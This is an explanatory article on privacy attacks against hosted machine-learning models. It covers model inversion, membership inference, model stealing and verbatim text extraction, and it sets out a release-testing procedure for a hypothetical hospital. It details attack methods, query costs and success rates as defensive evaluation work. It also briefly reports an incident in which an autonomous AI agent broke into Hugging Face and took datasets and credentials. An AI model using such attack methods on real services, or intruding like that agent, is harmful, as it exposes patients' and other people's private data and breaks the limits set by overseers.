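# Defending hosted machine learning services against model inversion and infrastructure attacks

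## What a hosted model exposes, and to whom

A hosted machine learning service is a trained model that an organisation runs on servers and lets other people use over a network. A bank may use one to score loan applications, and a phone company may use one to transcribe speech. The records used to train the model are often more sensitive than anything the service should give out. Attackers can infer these records from the model's answers, or they can break into the machines that store the records and run the model.

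A hypothetical hospital group runs two such services. One is a face classifier, which receives a photograph and returns the name of one of 1,000 enrolled people. It was trained on 30 photographs of each person. The other is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. The group fine-tuned it (trained an existing general model further) on discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. Both services run on machines the group rents from a cloud company with many other customers.

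### From data store to answer

During training, a program feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts a large collection of numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. It repeats this many times. When training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run it. The face classifier no longer needs its 30,000 photographs to work, but they influenced its weights, so the model can leak data from the photographs even when they aren't shipped with it.

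In an inference request, a client sends an input to the finished model, and the model computes an output. Clients make requests through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of rules for what a program may send and what it will get back. A nurse's tablet uses the classifier's API when it submits a photograph and receives a name.

Classifiers of this kind compute a name in two steps, which *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) writes as f(x) = t(f̃(x)). The inner function f̃ turns the photograph x into confidence scores, one number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the outer function t picks the answer with the highest score. In the hospital's case, f̃ gives 1,000 scores and t gives one name. An API can return only the name, but Fredrikson and colleagues found that services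 commonly returned the scores too.

The whole chain looks like this:

data store → training pipeline → weights file → inference server → API → answer

The training pipeline consists of the programs that clean the data and run the training. The inference server is the software that loads a model and answers requests. Logs and credentials sit beside the chain. The logs record requests and sometimes answers, and the credentials are the passwords and access keys that the parts use to identify themselves to one another. Databricks (2024), which sells a data platform, divides the same chain into 12 parts. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describing Google's practice, sort what needs protecting into four broader groups: AI applications, training datasets, models and supporting infrastructure.

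### Two routes to the training data

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues distinguished two routes to private data. A provider might lose training data or query logs to insiders or a break-in, a danger they considered important but familiar and set aside. They studied clients who only send permitted queries. Either route can expose training photographs, but many safeguards work against only one.

Suppose someone with an ordinary account on the face service knows an enrolled person's name and wants to see her face. He submits an image, reads the score beside her name, alters the image so that the score rises, and repeats. With enough requests, the image may come to resemble her. Encryption doesn't stop him, because it protects the scores only from third parties, and his own computer decrypts them. A firewall doesn't stop him either, because his requests are permitted traffic. NIST (2025), the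 US standards institute, points out that cryptographic methods can protect the data throughout training and still leave a finished model that leaks information to the people who query it.

Suppose the hospital trained its language model with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit, given by two numbers ε and δ, on how much one record can change what training produces. The limit covers the weights and whatever anyone computes from them, but not the doctors' letters in the data store, which an intruder can read as written. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real break-in at the company, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

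### Likenesses, membership, text and the model itself

Model inversion means reconstructing training data, or a recognisable likeness of it, from a trained model's outputs or internals. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as a search for a reverse mapping f⁻¹. The attacker has a trained model f and prior knowledge K, and wants f⁻¹(f, K) to yield samples as close as possible to the training set. K is often easy to get. For example, anyone can collect faces from the internet and learn from them what faces generally look like.

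Definitions of model inversion differ on how closely the result must match the training data. NIST uses the term for producing a representative of a class, similar to the training images, and holds that inversion cannot directly recover the images themselves. The *Model inversion* entry in a draft by the security certification body HITRUST gives that definition and another that equates inversion with data reconstruction. The difference matters little to the hospital, because a picture that lets a stranger recognise an enrolled person does harm whether or not it matches any of her 30 photographs.

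Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering its content. It works because models tend to give more confident predictions for records they were trained on. The harm depends on what membership implies. The face classifier returns names, so its users can already find out who is enrolled. The presence of a discharge letter in the training data, however, reveals that the person was a patient. The law firm Hogan Lovells relays a similar hypothetical from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, in which an attacker uses a model based on hospital records, together with other personal information, to infer that somebody visited the hospital while it was collecting the data.

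Memorised text is training text that a language model can reproduce word for word or almost exactly. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish extracting this text from inversion by the method used. Inversion builds an input by solving an optimisation problem, while extraction prompts a generative model repeatedly until it outputs training text. The results also differ, since inverting the face classifier gives a likeness, while extraction from the letters model could give a patient's name and diagnosis in the doctor's own words.

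Attackers can steal a model through permitted queries or by breaking into the infrastructure. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an attacker can collect the service's answers to permitted queries and train a separate model to imitate them. An intruder can instead copy the weights file. The imitation contains no more about the hospital's photographs than the answers revealed, whereas the file contains everything the weights retain. NIST notes that differential privacy gives no guarantee against theft because it protects the training data, not the model. Theft also makes other attacks easier. Wang and Luan point out that someone with a copy can work on inverting it offline, where the original service's access controls and usage limits don't apply.

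Some vendor documents group these threats together. Snowflake's *AI Security Framework* (2024) lists crafted prompts and data store break-ins under one heading, training data leakage, and recommends differential privacy and access controls in a single list. A reader who adopted only one of these two remedies could remain exposed to one of the attacks without knowing it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* treats membership inference, model inversion and model stealing as separate threats.

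### The warfarin and face studies

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, a black-box attacker sees its answers with confidence scores, and a label-only attacker sees just the final answer. (NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data.) Zhou and colleagues add the case of services that return a hidden representation, the model's internal numerical summary of an input. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the input from it.

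The term "model inversion" comes from a medical study, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues trained a model on 2,644 patients to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from age, height, other medicines and two genes. They then used a patient's actual dose and background to find the genetic variant that best fitted the model's predictions. They guessed the variant of one gene correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. For the other gene, they did no better than always guessing the most common variant.

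By later definitions this was attribute inference, filling in one missing field of a record whose other fields the attacker largely knows. Most of the gain did not depend on the patient having been in the training data. For the first gene, guesses were only about three percentage points more accurate for training patients than for others. The model had captured a real relation between gene and dose that also holds for people outside the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues also tried differential privacy, using the methods of 2014. At ε of 1 or below, it removed the difference between training patients and others. But in simulated clinical trials the private models, at ε up to 5, raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary fixed dosing.

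The 2015 paper extended the attack from recovering a missing field to reconstructing a face. Fredrikson and colleagues used a public set of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people. They trained three kinds of neural network on seven photographs of each person and kept the other three for testing. Starting from a name, they searched for the image that the network scored most highly for it. They showed the result to paid online workers, who picked the matching person from five photographs or said that the person was absent. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five, compared with just under 20% for guessing. The two more complex networks produced fainter or blurrier faces.

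Those reconstructions used white-box access and took 1.4 seconds for the simplest network. Using only that network's scores, the attack took about a minute and produced images that looked identical to the white-box ones. For the more complex networks, it was estimated to take 50 to 80 days per face, because each step of the search needed roughly 20,000 queries. Rounding the simplest network's scores to the nearest 0.05 was enough to spoil the image, but no attack adapted to the rounding was tested.

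It was unclear how much this proved about neural networks in general, because the simplest network had no hidden layers and amounted to a standard statistical regression. Jia's *The Secret Revealer* described earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing, then presented a method using generative models that inverted deep networks with high success rates. The hospital's classifier covers 25 times as many people as the 2015 set, so the early successes and the 80-day estimate are weak evidence about it, and the group has to test its own model.

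### Five positions

In the 2014 and 2015 studies, the assumed attacker could use a model but had no access to the provider's systems. Anyone defending a hosted service must also consider attackers in four other positions.

| Position | What the attacker can see | What is at risk in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Public user: anyone with permission to send requests | Their own inputs and the answers, with scores if the API returns them | Likenesses of enrolled people; membership and memorised text from the letters; an imitation of either model |
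| Fellow tenant: another customer on the same machines | Their own programs and data; traces of a neighbour's activity in shared hardware; more if the separation fails | Requests in progress; weights in memory; stored data if the separation fails |
| Network observer: someone on the path between client and server | Size and timing of encrypted messages; contents where encryption is missing | Photographs and text that staff are sending now; training data if it crosses the network unencrypted |
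| Insider or host operator: hospital or cloud staff with administrative access | Potentially everything on the machines they run | Photographs, letters, weights, logs and live requests |
| Intruder: an outsider who has broken into a machine or stolen service credentials | Whatever that machine or those credentials can reach | Anything from one log file to all of the above |

A nurse with a login counts as a public user as long as she only sends requests. Fellow tenants can also count as public users if customers share a model as well as machines. Snowflake describes an arrangement in which a provider trains one model on the pooled, anonymised data of consenting customers. If the hospital joined such a pool, every other customer could query a model trained on its letters.

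The network observer threatens current patients more than the people in the training set. Even good encryption leaves side channels, which leak information through timing, size, memory or power use rather than through the answer itself. Snowflake gives the example of a speech recogniser whose response times let an attacker infer that certain keywords were spoken.

Insiders who can open the data store can see the training photographs directly, so they don't need inversion. The cloud company's staff might need it, depending on where the hospital group trains its model. If the group trained on its own premises and rented machines only to answer requests, the staff would have access to the weights but not the training photographs, and would need white-box inversion to try to reconstruct the faces.

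An intruder can gain further access within hours. Someone who reaches only the inference server can still copy the weights, and may then use stolen credentials to get into the data store. This is why the credentials in the Hugging Face incident matter as much as the datasets.

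## Testing a classifier for reconstruction and membership leaks

The hospital group can measure how much its face classifier leaks by attacking it before release. In one test, the group tries to reconstruct an enrolled person's face from her name. In another, it tries to determine whether a given photograph was among the 30,000 in the training set. Both tests are easy to run badly, and a badly run test underestimates the leak.

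### Inversion as a search for an image

Let p(y|x) be the confidence score that the classifier gives to name y for image x. A reconstruction attack looks for the image that maximises

log p(y|x) + λ·R(x)

where R(x) is higher for more realistic images and λ sets how much realism counts. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of this quantity, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise it fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, computes the gradient again, and carries on until the total stops rising.

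In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues searched for an image by changing its pixels directly, a method that works poorly on deep networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nearly all combinations of them look like noise. A deep network may still give some of that noise a high score for a name, so the search can end at an image that doesn't show a person.

*The Secret Revealer* got round this by searching inside an image generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. After training on enough public photographs, the generator G can turn a short list of random numbers, z, into a convincing face. The attacker then adjusts z instead of the pixels to maximise log p(y|G(z)) + λ·R(z). *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues,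 2025) gives this as the general form of recent attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) attribute the improvement to a smaller search space. Every candidate is now a face, so the search only has to find the right person's. The generator's training photographs need not include the enrolled woman, because they supply the general structure of faces and the classifier's scores guide the search towards her features.

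### What each level of access costs in queries

A white-box attacker runs the whole search on a private copy of the model, so it leaves no trace in the service's logs. An attacker who sees only scores can't compute the gradient and has to estimate a search direction from the scores, which takes many queries. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier score-based attack needed 80,000 queries per person, while the paper's own attack needs 3,500. It uses 2,500 to train a local imitation of the classifier, attacks the imitation to get a good starting face, and uses the other 1,000 to refine that face against the real service. At $0.001 per query, the low end of the commercial prices the paper quotes, one face costs $3.50.

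Removing the scores doesn't stop the search. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, inverted face classifiers that returned only a name. Their attack generates faces until the classifier gives one of them the target's name. That face rarely looks like her, since it may lie just inside the region of images that the classifier labels with her name. To move towards the middle of the region, the attack picks N points (usually 32) on a small sphere of radius R around the current z, asks for the label of each, and computes

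ĝ = (1/N) Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ)·uₙ

Here uₙ is the direction of the n-th point, and Φ is 0 if the classifier returned the target's name for that point and −1 if it returned another. The sum therefore points away from the places where the label changed. The attack steps in that direction, enlarges the sphere once the classifier returns the target's name for every point, and ends at the centre of the largest sphere it can fit. For linear classifiers, Kahla and colleagues proved that ĝ aligns with the true gradient as R grows.

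Kahla and colleagues ran a label-only attack on 300 of the 1,000 people in a classifier trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. By the usual scoring, the attack succeeded for 75.67% of them, using 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. On the same model, two white-box attacks reached 82% and 32%, and a score-based attack reached 1.67%. An attacker with scores also has the labels, so a score-based attack should do at least as well as a label-only one. Kahla and colleagues acknowledge that the score-based result was low because the method was poor.

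The attack's success also depended on the public photographs used to train the generator. The 75.67% success rate came from a generator trained on other people in CelebA, and training on a different collection, FFHQ, lowered it to 46%. Pubfig83 had only 33 people left over for training a generator, and switching to the larger and more varied FFHQ raised success from 66% to 80%.

In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) used the classifier's predicted labels to train an imitation of it, then ran a white-box attack on the imitation. Their attack accuracy on CelebA was 93.93%, compared with 73.93% when they reran Kahla's method.

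| Access | Attack | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Plug-and-Play Attack, as counted by Li and colleagues | 24,000, on the attacker's own copy | 995,000, on the attacker's own copy |
| Black-box | Reinforcement learning, as counted by Li and colleagues | 80,000 | 4 million |
| Black-box | Li and colleagues | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| Label-only | Kahla and colleagues | 10,000 to 16,000 | 500,000 to 800,000 |
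| Label-only | Nguyen and colleagues | 12.7 million to build the best imitation | No more than for one |

The studies used different models and image sizes, so the table gives orders of magnitude. Query counts differ even for a single attack. Nguyen and colleagues put Kahla's whole CelebA run at about 18 million queries, or 60,000 for each of 300 targets. Their count includes the search for starting faces, which may explain part of the difference. The lower figure is the safer basis for setting query limits.

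### Deciding whether a reconstruction succeeded

Researchers measured all the success rates above with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model but with a different architecture. They run it on each reconstruction and count a success when it returns the name of the person the attack targeted. The share of successes, called attack accuracy, is a substitute for having a person compare the faces.

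Patterns in an image may lead two classifiers trained for the same task on the same photographs to give it the same name, even though the face belongs to nobody in the set. Ho and colleagues point out that such images fit the definition of a Type I adversarial example, an input changed beyond human recognition that the model still labels the same way. To measure how often this happens, they gave a second classifier reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. In one set-up, it accepted 89.04% of them as the target. It accepted 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name.

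They then re-scored 27 published set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a model that takes both images and text. Gemini compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and judged whether they showed the same person. For the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) on a ResNet-18 face classifier, the measured success rate fell from 91.39% to 28.37%. For another attack, whose generator was trained on artistic portraits, it fell from 72.50% to 1.56%. Across the set-ups, the second classifier accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, and every attack's true success rate was below 80%.

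Gemini also makes errors. On real photographs, it correctly classified 93.84% of matching pairs as matches but also classified 4.41% of non-matching pairs as matches, and reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. However, Ho and colleagues report good agreement between Gemini and human judges, and error rates that size can't account for a fall from 91% to 28%.

Testers can also make the evaluation model less dependent on the target by training it on data that doesn't overlap with the target's, as *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) does. The pipeline also uses a vision-language model to describe each reconstruction in words, and it fine-tunes the evaluation model on the reconstructions to see how closely the fine-tuned model can match the target's performance on its task.

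### Thirteen models under an adapted attack

Tests can also miss a leak. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) asked how much of the privacy reported for recent defences is due to testing them with weak attacks. They used FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, and the 1,000 people with the most pictures in CelebA. The CelebA selection has 30,038 photographs, almost exactly as many as the hospital's training set.

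The comparison covered 13 ways of training a model. One was ordinary training with no defence, and eight were published defences against inversion. Three more, MixUp and two strengths of adversarial training, are common techniques that developers use for other reasons. In adversarial training, the model learns from images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. The last, AT-AT, is a research tool designed to make a model easy to mislead. Testing each method with two network designs (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169), two datasets and three versions of the attack gave 156 combinations.

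The standard attack, white-box PPA, aimed to reconstruct 100 people from each model. It used a generator trained on FFHQ, which contains none of the targets. Smith and colleagues kept the same models and generator and changed only two settings. They made the initial step size ten times larger and replaced the loss, the error measure that the search minimizes.

PPA normally uses Poincaré loss. One replacement was cross-entropy, L = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability the model assigns to name j, and qⱼ is 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Its gradient with respect to the target's raw score (the number before conversion to a probability) is p − q. As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, so the search stalls even if the face is still poor. The other replacement set q slightly above 1 for the target and slightly below 0 for the rest. With 1,000 names, the target's q is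 about 1.05, so the gradient never shrinks below about 0.05 in size and the search continues.

The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152, first under standard PPA and then under the strongest of the three versions. Test accuracy is how often the classifier identifies the right person in new photographs.

| Training method | FaceScrub test accuracy | FaceScrub attack accuracy | CelebA test accuracy | CelebA attack accuracy |
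|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% → 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID (limits what internal features retain of the input) | 95.0% | 39.1% → 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO (does the same while preserving the link to the answer) | 92.0% | 75.4% → 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI (trains only deeper layers on private photographs) | 89.1% | 15.1% → 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
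| RoLSS (removes a shortcut connection in the network) | 88.6% | 47.4% → 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF (weakens that connection) | 86.9% | 34.3% → 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| MIDRE (erases random patches of training photographs) | 94.1% | 45.6% → 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Trap-MID (plants decoy patterns) | 92.6% | 40.1% → 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| NegLS (makes the model overconfident) | 91.1% | 10.5% → 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
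| AT-AT (research tool) | 94.1% | 5.8% → 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of photographs) | 97.1% | 48.8% → 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% → 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% → 84.2% | 81.8% | 41.5% → 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% → 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6% → 36.4% |

Attack accuracy rose in 25 of the 26 cases. NegLS had looked like the best practical defence on FaceScrub, but attack accuracy against it rose 6.59-fold. Its developers had tested it against attacks with cross-entropy and with a higher step size, but never with both. Trap-MID leaked more under the adapted attack than the undefended model did under the standard one. The CelebA figures for RoLSS are low because its classifier identifies the right person only 53.7% of the time, so it has learned little about faces that an attack could recover.

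Smith and colleagues also scored the same saved reconstructions with a different second classifier, which had been adversarially trained and so relied more on visible facial structure. Standard PPA's success rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for the FaceScrub model with stronger adversarial training, but fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model. They treat neither classifier as the truth, and Ho's re-scoring of the same attack gives some reason to doubt the absolute percentages. The rise for NegLS is harder to dismiss because it appears with both classifiers (from 6.9% to 47.6% with the adversarially trained one), and the reconstructions also moved closer to the real photographs as measured by a separate face recognition network.

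The same two changes helped a different attack, IF-GMI, much less, raising its success on only three of the 13 FaceScrub models. NegLS was again among them, with success rising from 8.7% to 53.2%. On the undefended model, both changed versions scored below the original attack's 97.6%. No single setting is strongest on every model, so a tester has to run several attacks and keep the highest success rate.

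A low reconstruction rate may mean that the model is private, or only that the attack failed, so Smith and colleagues describe the measured rate as a lower bound on exposure. They also offer a partial check that doesn't depend on any attack. Torp and colleagues found that leakage from three types of defence closely tracked adversarial robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its answers when someone makes tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the input. The relation seemed to break down for newer defences. With adapted attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator, however, a formula fitted to the original defences and undefended models predicted leakage from the others fairly well (a pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is a correlation in face classifiers, with plenty of scatter, but if a model is robust and appears to leak almost nothing, the tester should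 first suspect that the attack failed.

### Membership inference by likelihood ratio

A membership test tries to determine whether a single photograph was in the training data. The simplest version flags every photograph whose confidence score exceeds one fixed threshold. This confuses training photographs with ones that are easy to classify, since a sharp, well-lit portrait gets a high score whether or not the model was trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each record makes the test much stronger.

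*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which does this by comparing how models behave when trained with and without the photograph.

1. The tester trains many shadow models, which have the same architecture and training method as the target. Some have the photograph in their training data and others don't.
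2. For each shadow model, the tester takes the score p that it gives the correct name and converts it to φ = log(p/(1−p)). *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains that this makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the photograph and another to the values from those that didn't.
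4. The tester computes φ for the target model and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the photograph counts as a member.

Suppose that for one photograph the "out" curve centres on 2 and the "in" curve on 4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target gives the right name a score of 0.98, φ is about 3.9 and the ratio is about 5. The score is therefore about five times as likely if the model trained on the photograph as if it did not. For an easy portrait, both curves might centre on 3.9, and the same score would give a ratio of 1 and no information about whether the model trained on it.

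*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) justifies the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which no other test catches more true cases at the same false-positive rate. This holds only if the curves are right, which takes enough shadow models and a close match to the target's training. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) lists what the attacker must know, and an outsider has to guess at the training method and collect similar data. The hospital already has the method and the data, so its own test should be stronger than most outsiders could manage. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an offline version that needs less computation and does not use the "in" models.

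Carlini and colleagues argue against judging such tests by average accuracy. In a mix of 30,000 training photographs and 30,000 others, an attack that flags 300 training photographs and nothing else has an average accuracy of 50.5%, barely better than guessing, yet it identifies those 300 with certainty. An attack that flags 60% of the training photographs and 40% of the others has an accuracy of 60%, but two in five of the photographs it flags were not in the training set, so it proves little about any one photograph. They therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. By that measure, most earlier attacks did poorly, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

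### A release test for the face classifier

The studies measure leakage but give no acceptable level. The hospital group has to set its limits before it sees any results, and the limits suggested here are based on judgement.

1. **Auxiliary data.** The group should prepare at least two generators, both without any enrolled people. One learns from a large and varied public collection such as FFHQ. The other learns from photographs that resemble the hospital's in framing, lighting and the mix of people, because Kahla's CelebA results were much better with closely matched data. An insider could probably obtain such photographs.

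2. **White-box attacks.** The group runs PPA and IF-GMI, each with its standard settings and with both of Smith's changes, using both generators. If it trained the model with a defence, it should also write an attack aimed at that defence. It should attack all 1,000 people. If it tried only 100 and recognised none, as many as 3% of the whole group, or 30 people, could still be exposed to the very same attack.

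3. **Attacks through the API.** The group repeats the exercise with Li's attack if the service returns scores, and with both label-only methods in any case. In principle someone with the weights can do anything that someone with labels can. In practice Kahla's label-only attack beat one of the white-box attacks by more than two to one, so a white-box pass doesn't make these runs unnecessary. They also show how many queries a face costs, which the group will need when it sets limits on use.

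4. **A control.** The same attacks run against an undefended classifier trained on the same photographs. If they recover almost nobody there, the test has failed and says nothing about the release candidate. The group should also record test accuracy and adversarial robustness for both models.

5. **Scoring.** A standard classifier, an adversarially trained one and a vision-language model sort the reconstructions, and anything that one of them accepts goes to people. The vision-language model should run on the hospital's own machines, since sending enrolled photographs to an outside company would be a disclosure in itself. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that Ho and colleagues tried, accepted 88.51% of matching pairs and 5.50% of non-matching ones. The group should also send people a random sample of the rejected images, to catch faces that all three missed.

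6. **Human judges.** Five people each try to pick the target from five photographs, with the option of saying that she is absent. The other four faces must match her in age, sex and skin colour, or a generic face of the right type would pass. If at least four judges pick her, a fresh panel repeats the task with different faces. Judges guessing independently would get through both rounds for fewer than one person in 20,000.

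7. **Membership.** The group trains shadow models on random halves of the 30,000 photographs and treats each in turn as the target. This tests the training method and not the exact file it will release, so the final model has to use the same method. Each model has 15,000 photographs it never saw, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 15 wrong flags among them. Querying slightly shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph makes the test stronger.

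The group should not release the classifier if even one person is recognised by both panels, whichever attack produced the face. White-box attacks count because the classifier will run on rented machines whose operator may be able to copy the weights. The group should also withhold the classifier if a control fails, since it would then have no evidence either way.

For membership, random guessing would identify 0.1% of training photographs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A reasonable limit for the detection rate is ten times that, or 1%. The classifier already reveals who is enrolled, so the direct harm is small, but a detection rate above 1% shows that the model is retaining details of individual photographs. The likelihood ratios also rank the photographs by exposure, so the group can review the most exposed ones and remove them. If the group later trains with differential privacy, Carlini's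 test can help estimate a bound on ε.

Repeating all of this for every minor update would take a lot of computing time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of the model's average loss on new data to its average loss on training data. This ratio takes minutes to compute, and a jump in it after retraining is a good reason to rerun the membership test. Checking the ratio does not replace the reconstruction attacks, which the group should repeat whenever it changes the architecture, the defence or the people enrolled. Based on the CelebA figures, an undefended classifier of this size would very probably fail the first time it is tested.

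## Testing a language model for memorised training text

The hospital group's letters model can leak training data more directly than its face classifier. The letters model outputs text, so it may write out part of a discharge letter from its training set. Before release, the group needs to know which passages the model can reproduce, how many attempts that takes, and whether an outsider could tell that a particular letter was in the training set.

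### Why models repeat training text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the text the model should produce. The loss falls to zero only if the model gives every one of those tokens a probability of 1. A model can get part of the way by learning general patterns, such as how doctors phrase a diagnosis. General patterns don't predict a patient's record number, so unless the number is also in the input, the model can reduce its loss on those digits only by storing something about them.

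Repetition makes this more likely. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on them. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, so a model memorises a password that appears once in a small set better than the same password in a large one. This raises the risk for the hospital, because a set of discharge letters is far smaller than these training sets and fine-tuning often passes over it several times.

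Larger models also memorise more. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 10,000 emails from its training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of an email and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The model with 1 billion weights did so for 0.76% of the emails, the one with 2.8 billion for 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion for 3.07%.

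The amount of memorised text a test finds also depends on the length of the prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models between 25 and 800 tokens of a book and measured how likely they were to produce the next 50. Longer prompts drew out more memorised text, although the gains levelled off and parts of most books could not be extracted at any length tested. Someone who already has half of a discharge letter may therefore extract more from the model than someone who has none of it, and a test that uses only short prompts will miss some memorised text.

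### Extraction with and without a known opening

The standard measure of memorisation is called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and counts a success if the model returns the suffix word for word. The tester usually runs the model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each passage gets one attempt and a yes-or-no result.

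Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model would reproduce fairly often if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. In one case that Hayes and colleagues describe, the model ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row and then ranked the next one second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, which most services use, the model would have produced the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

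Their alternative, (n, p)-discoverable extraction, asks how many attempts n an attacker needs to get the suffix at least once with probability p. If p_z is the chance of getting it in a single attempt, the chance of failing n times is (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the passage with a p_z of 16.2%, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of success. The tester can calculate p_z without making those attempts, by running the model over the text once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each suffix token. With enough attempts, the extraction rate on the emails rose from 1.3% to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion-weight model and from 3.07% to 16.07% for the largest one.

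With so many attempts, a model might produce some passages by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 attempts, the 2.8-billion-weight model produced 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails, so nearly all the matches with training emails came from memorisation.

An outsider who doesn't have the opening of any letter can still generate a large amount of text from unrelated prompts and look through it for passages that seem to come from real documents. The hospital can run this test more effectively because it can check every output against the full set of letters. The test shows what the model tends to reproduce from unrelated prompts, but it misses letters that come out only after the right opening, so the group needs both tests.

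In early extraction research published in 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used only query access to recover hundreds of word-for-word training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product trained to behave as a conversational assistant, using prompts unrelated to the text they recovered. Because they didn't know what was in the training data, they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a collection of text that resembled it. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

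### Whole books

Averages can hide severe memorisation of particular texts. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and computed p_z for the second half of each window. They counted a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. The work took 394 days of GPU time.

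About 0.6% of random passages from the wider book collection were extractable from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But the model had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues got it to write out an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the first few words. As a control, they ran the test on books published after the model was trained, and it detected only copyright notices and popular quotations.

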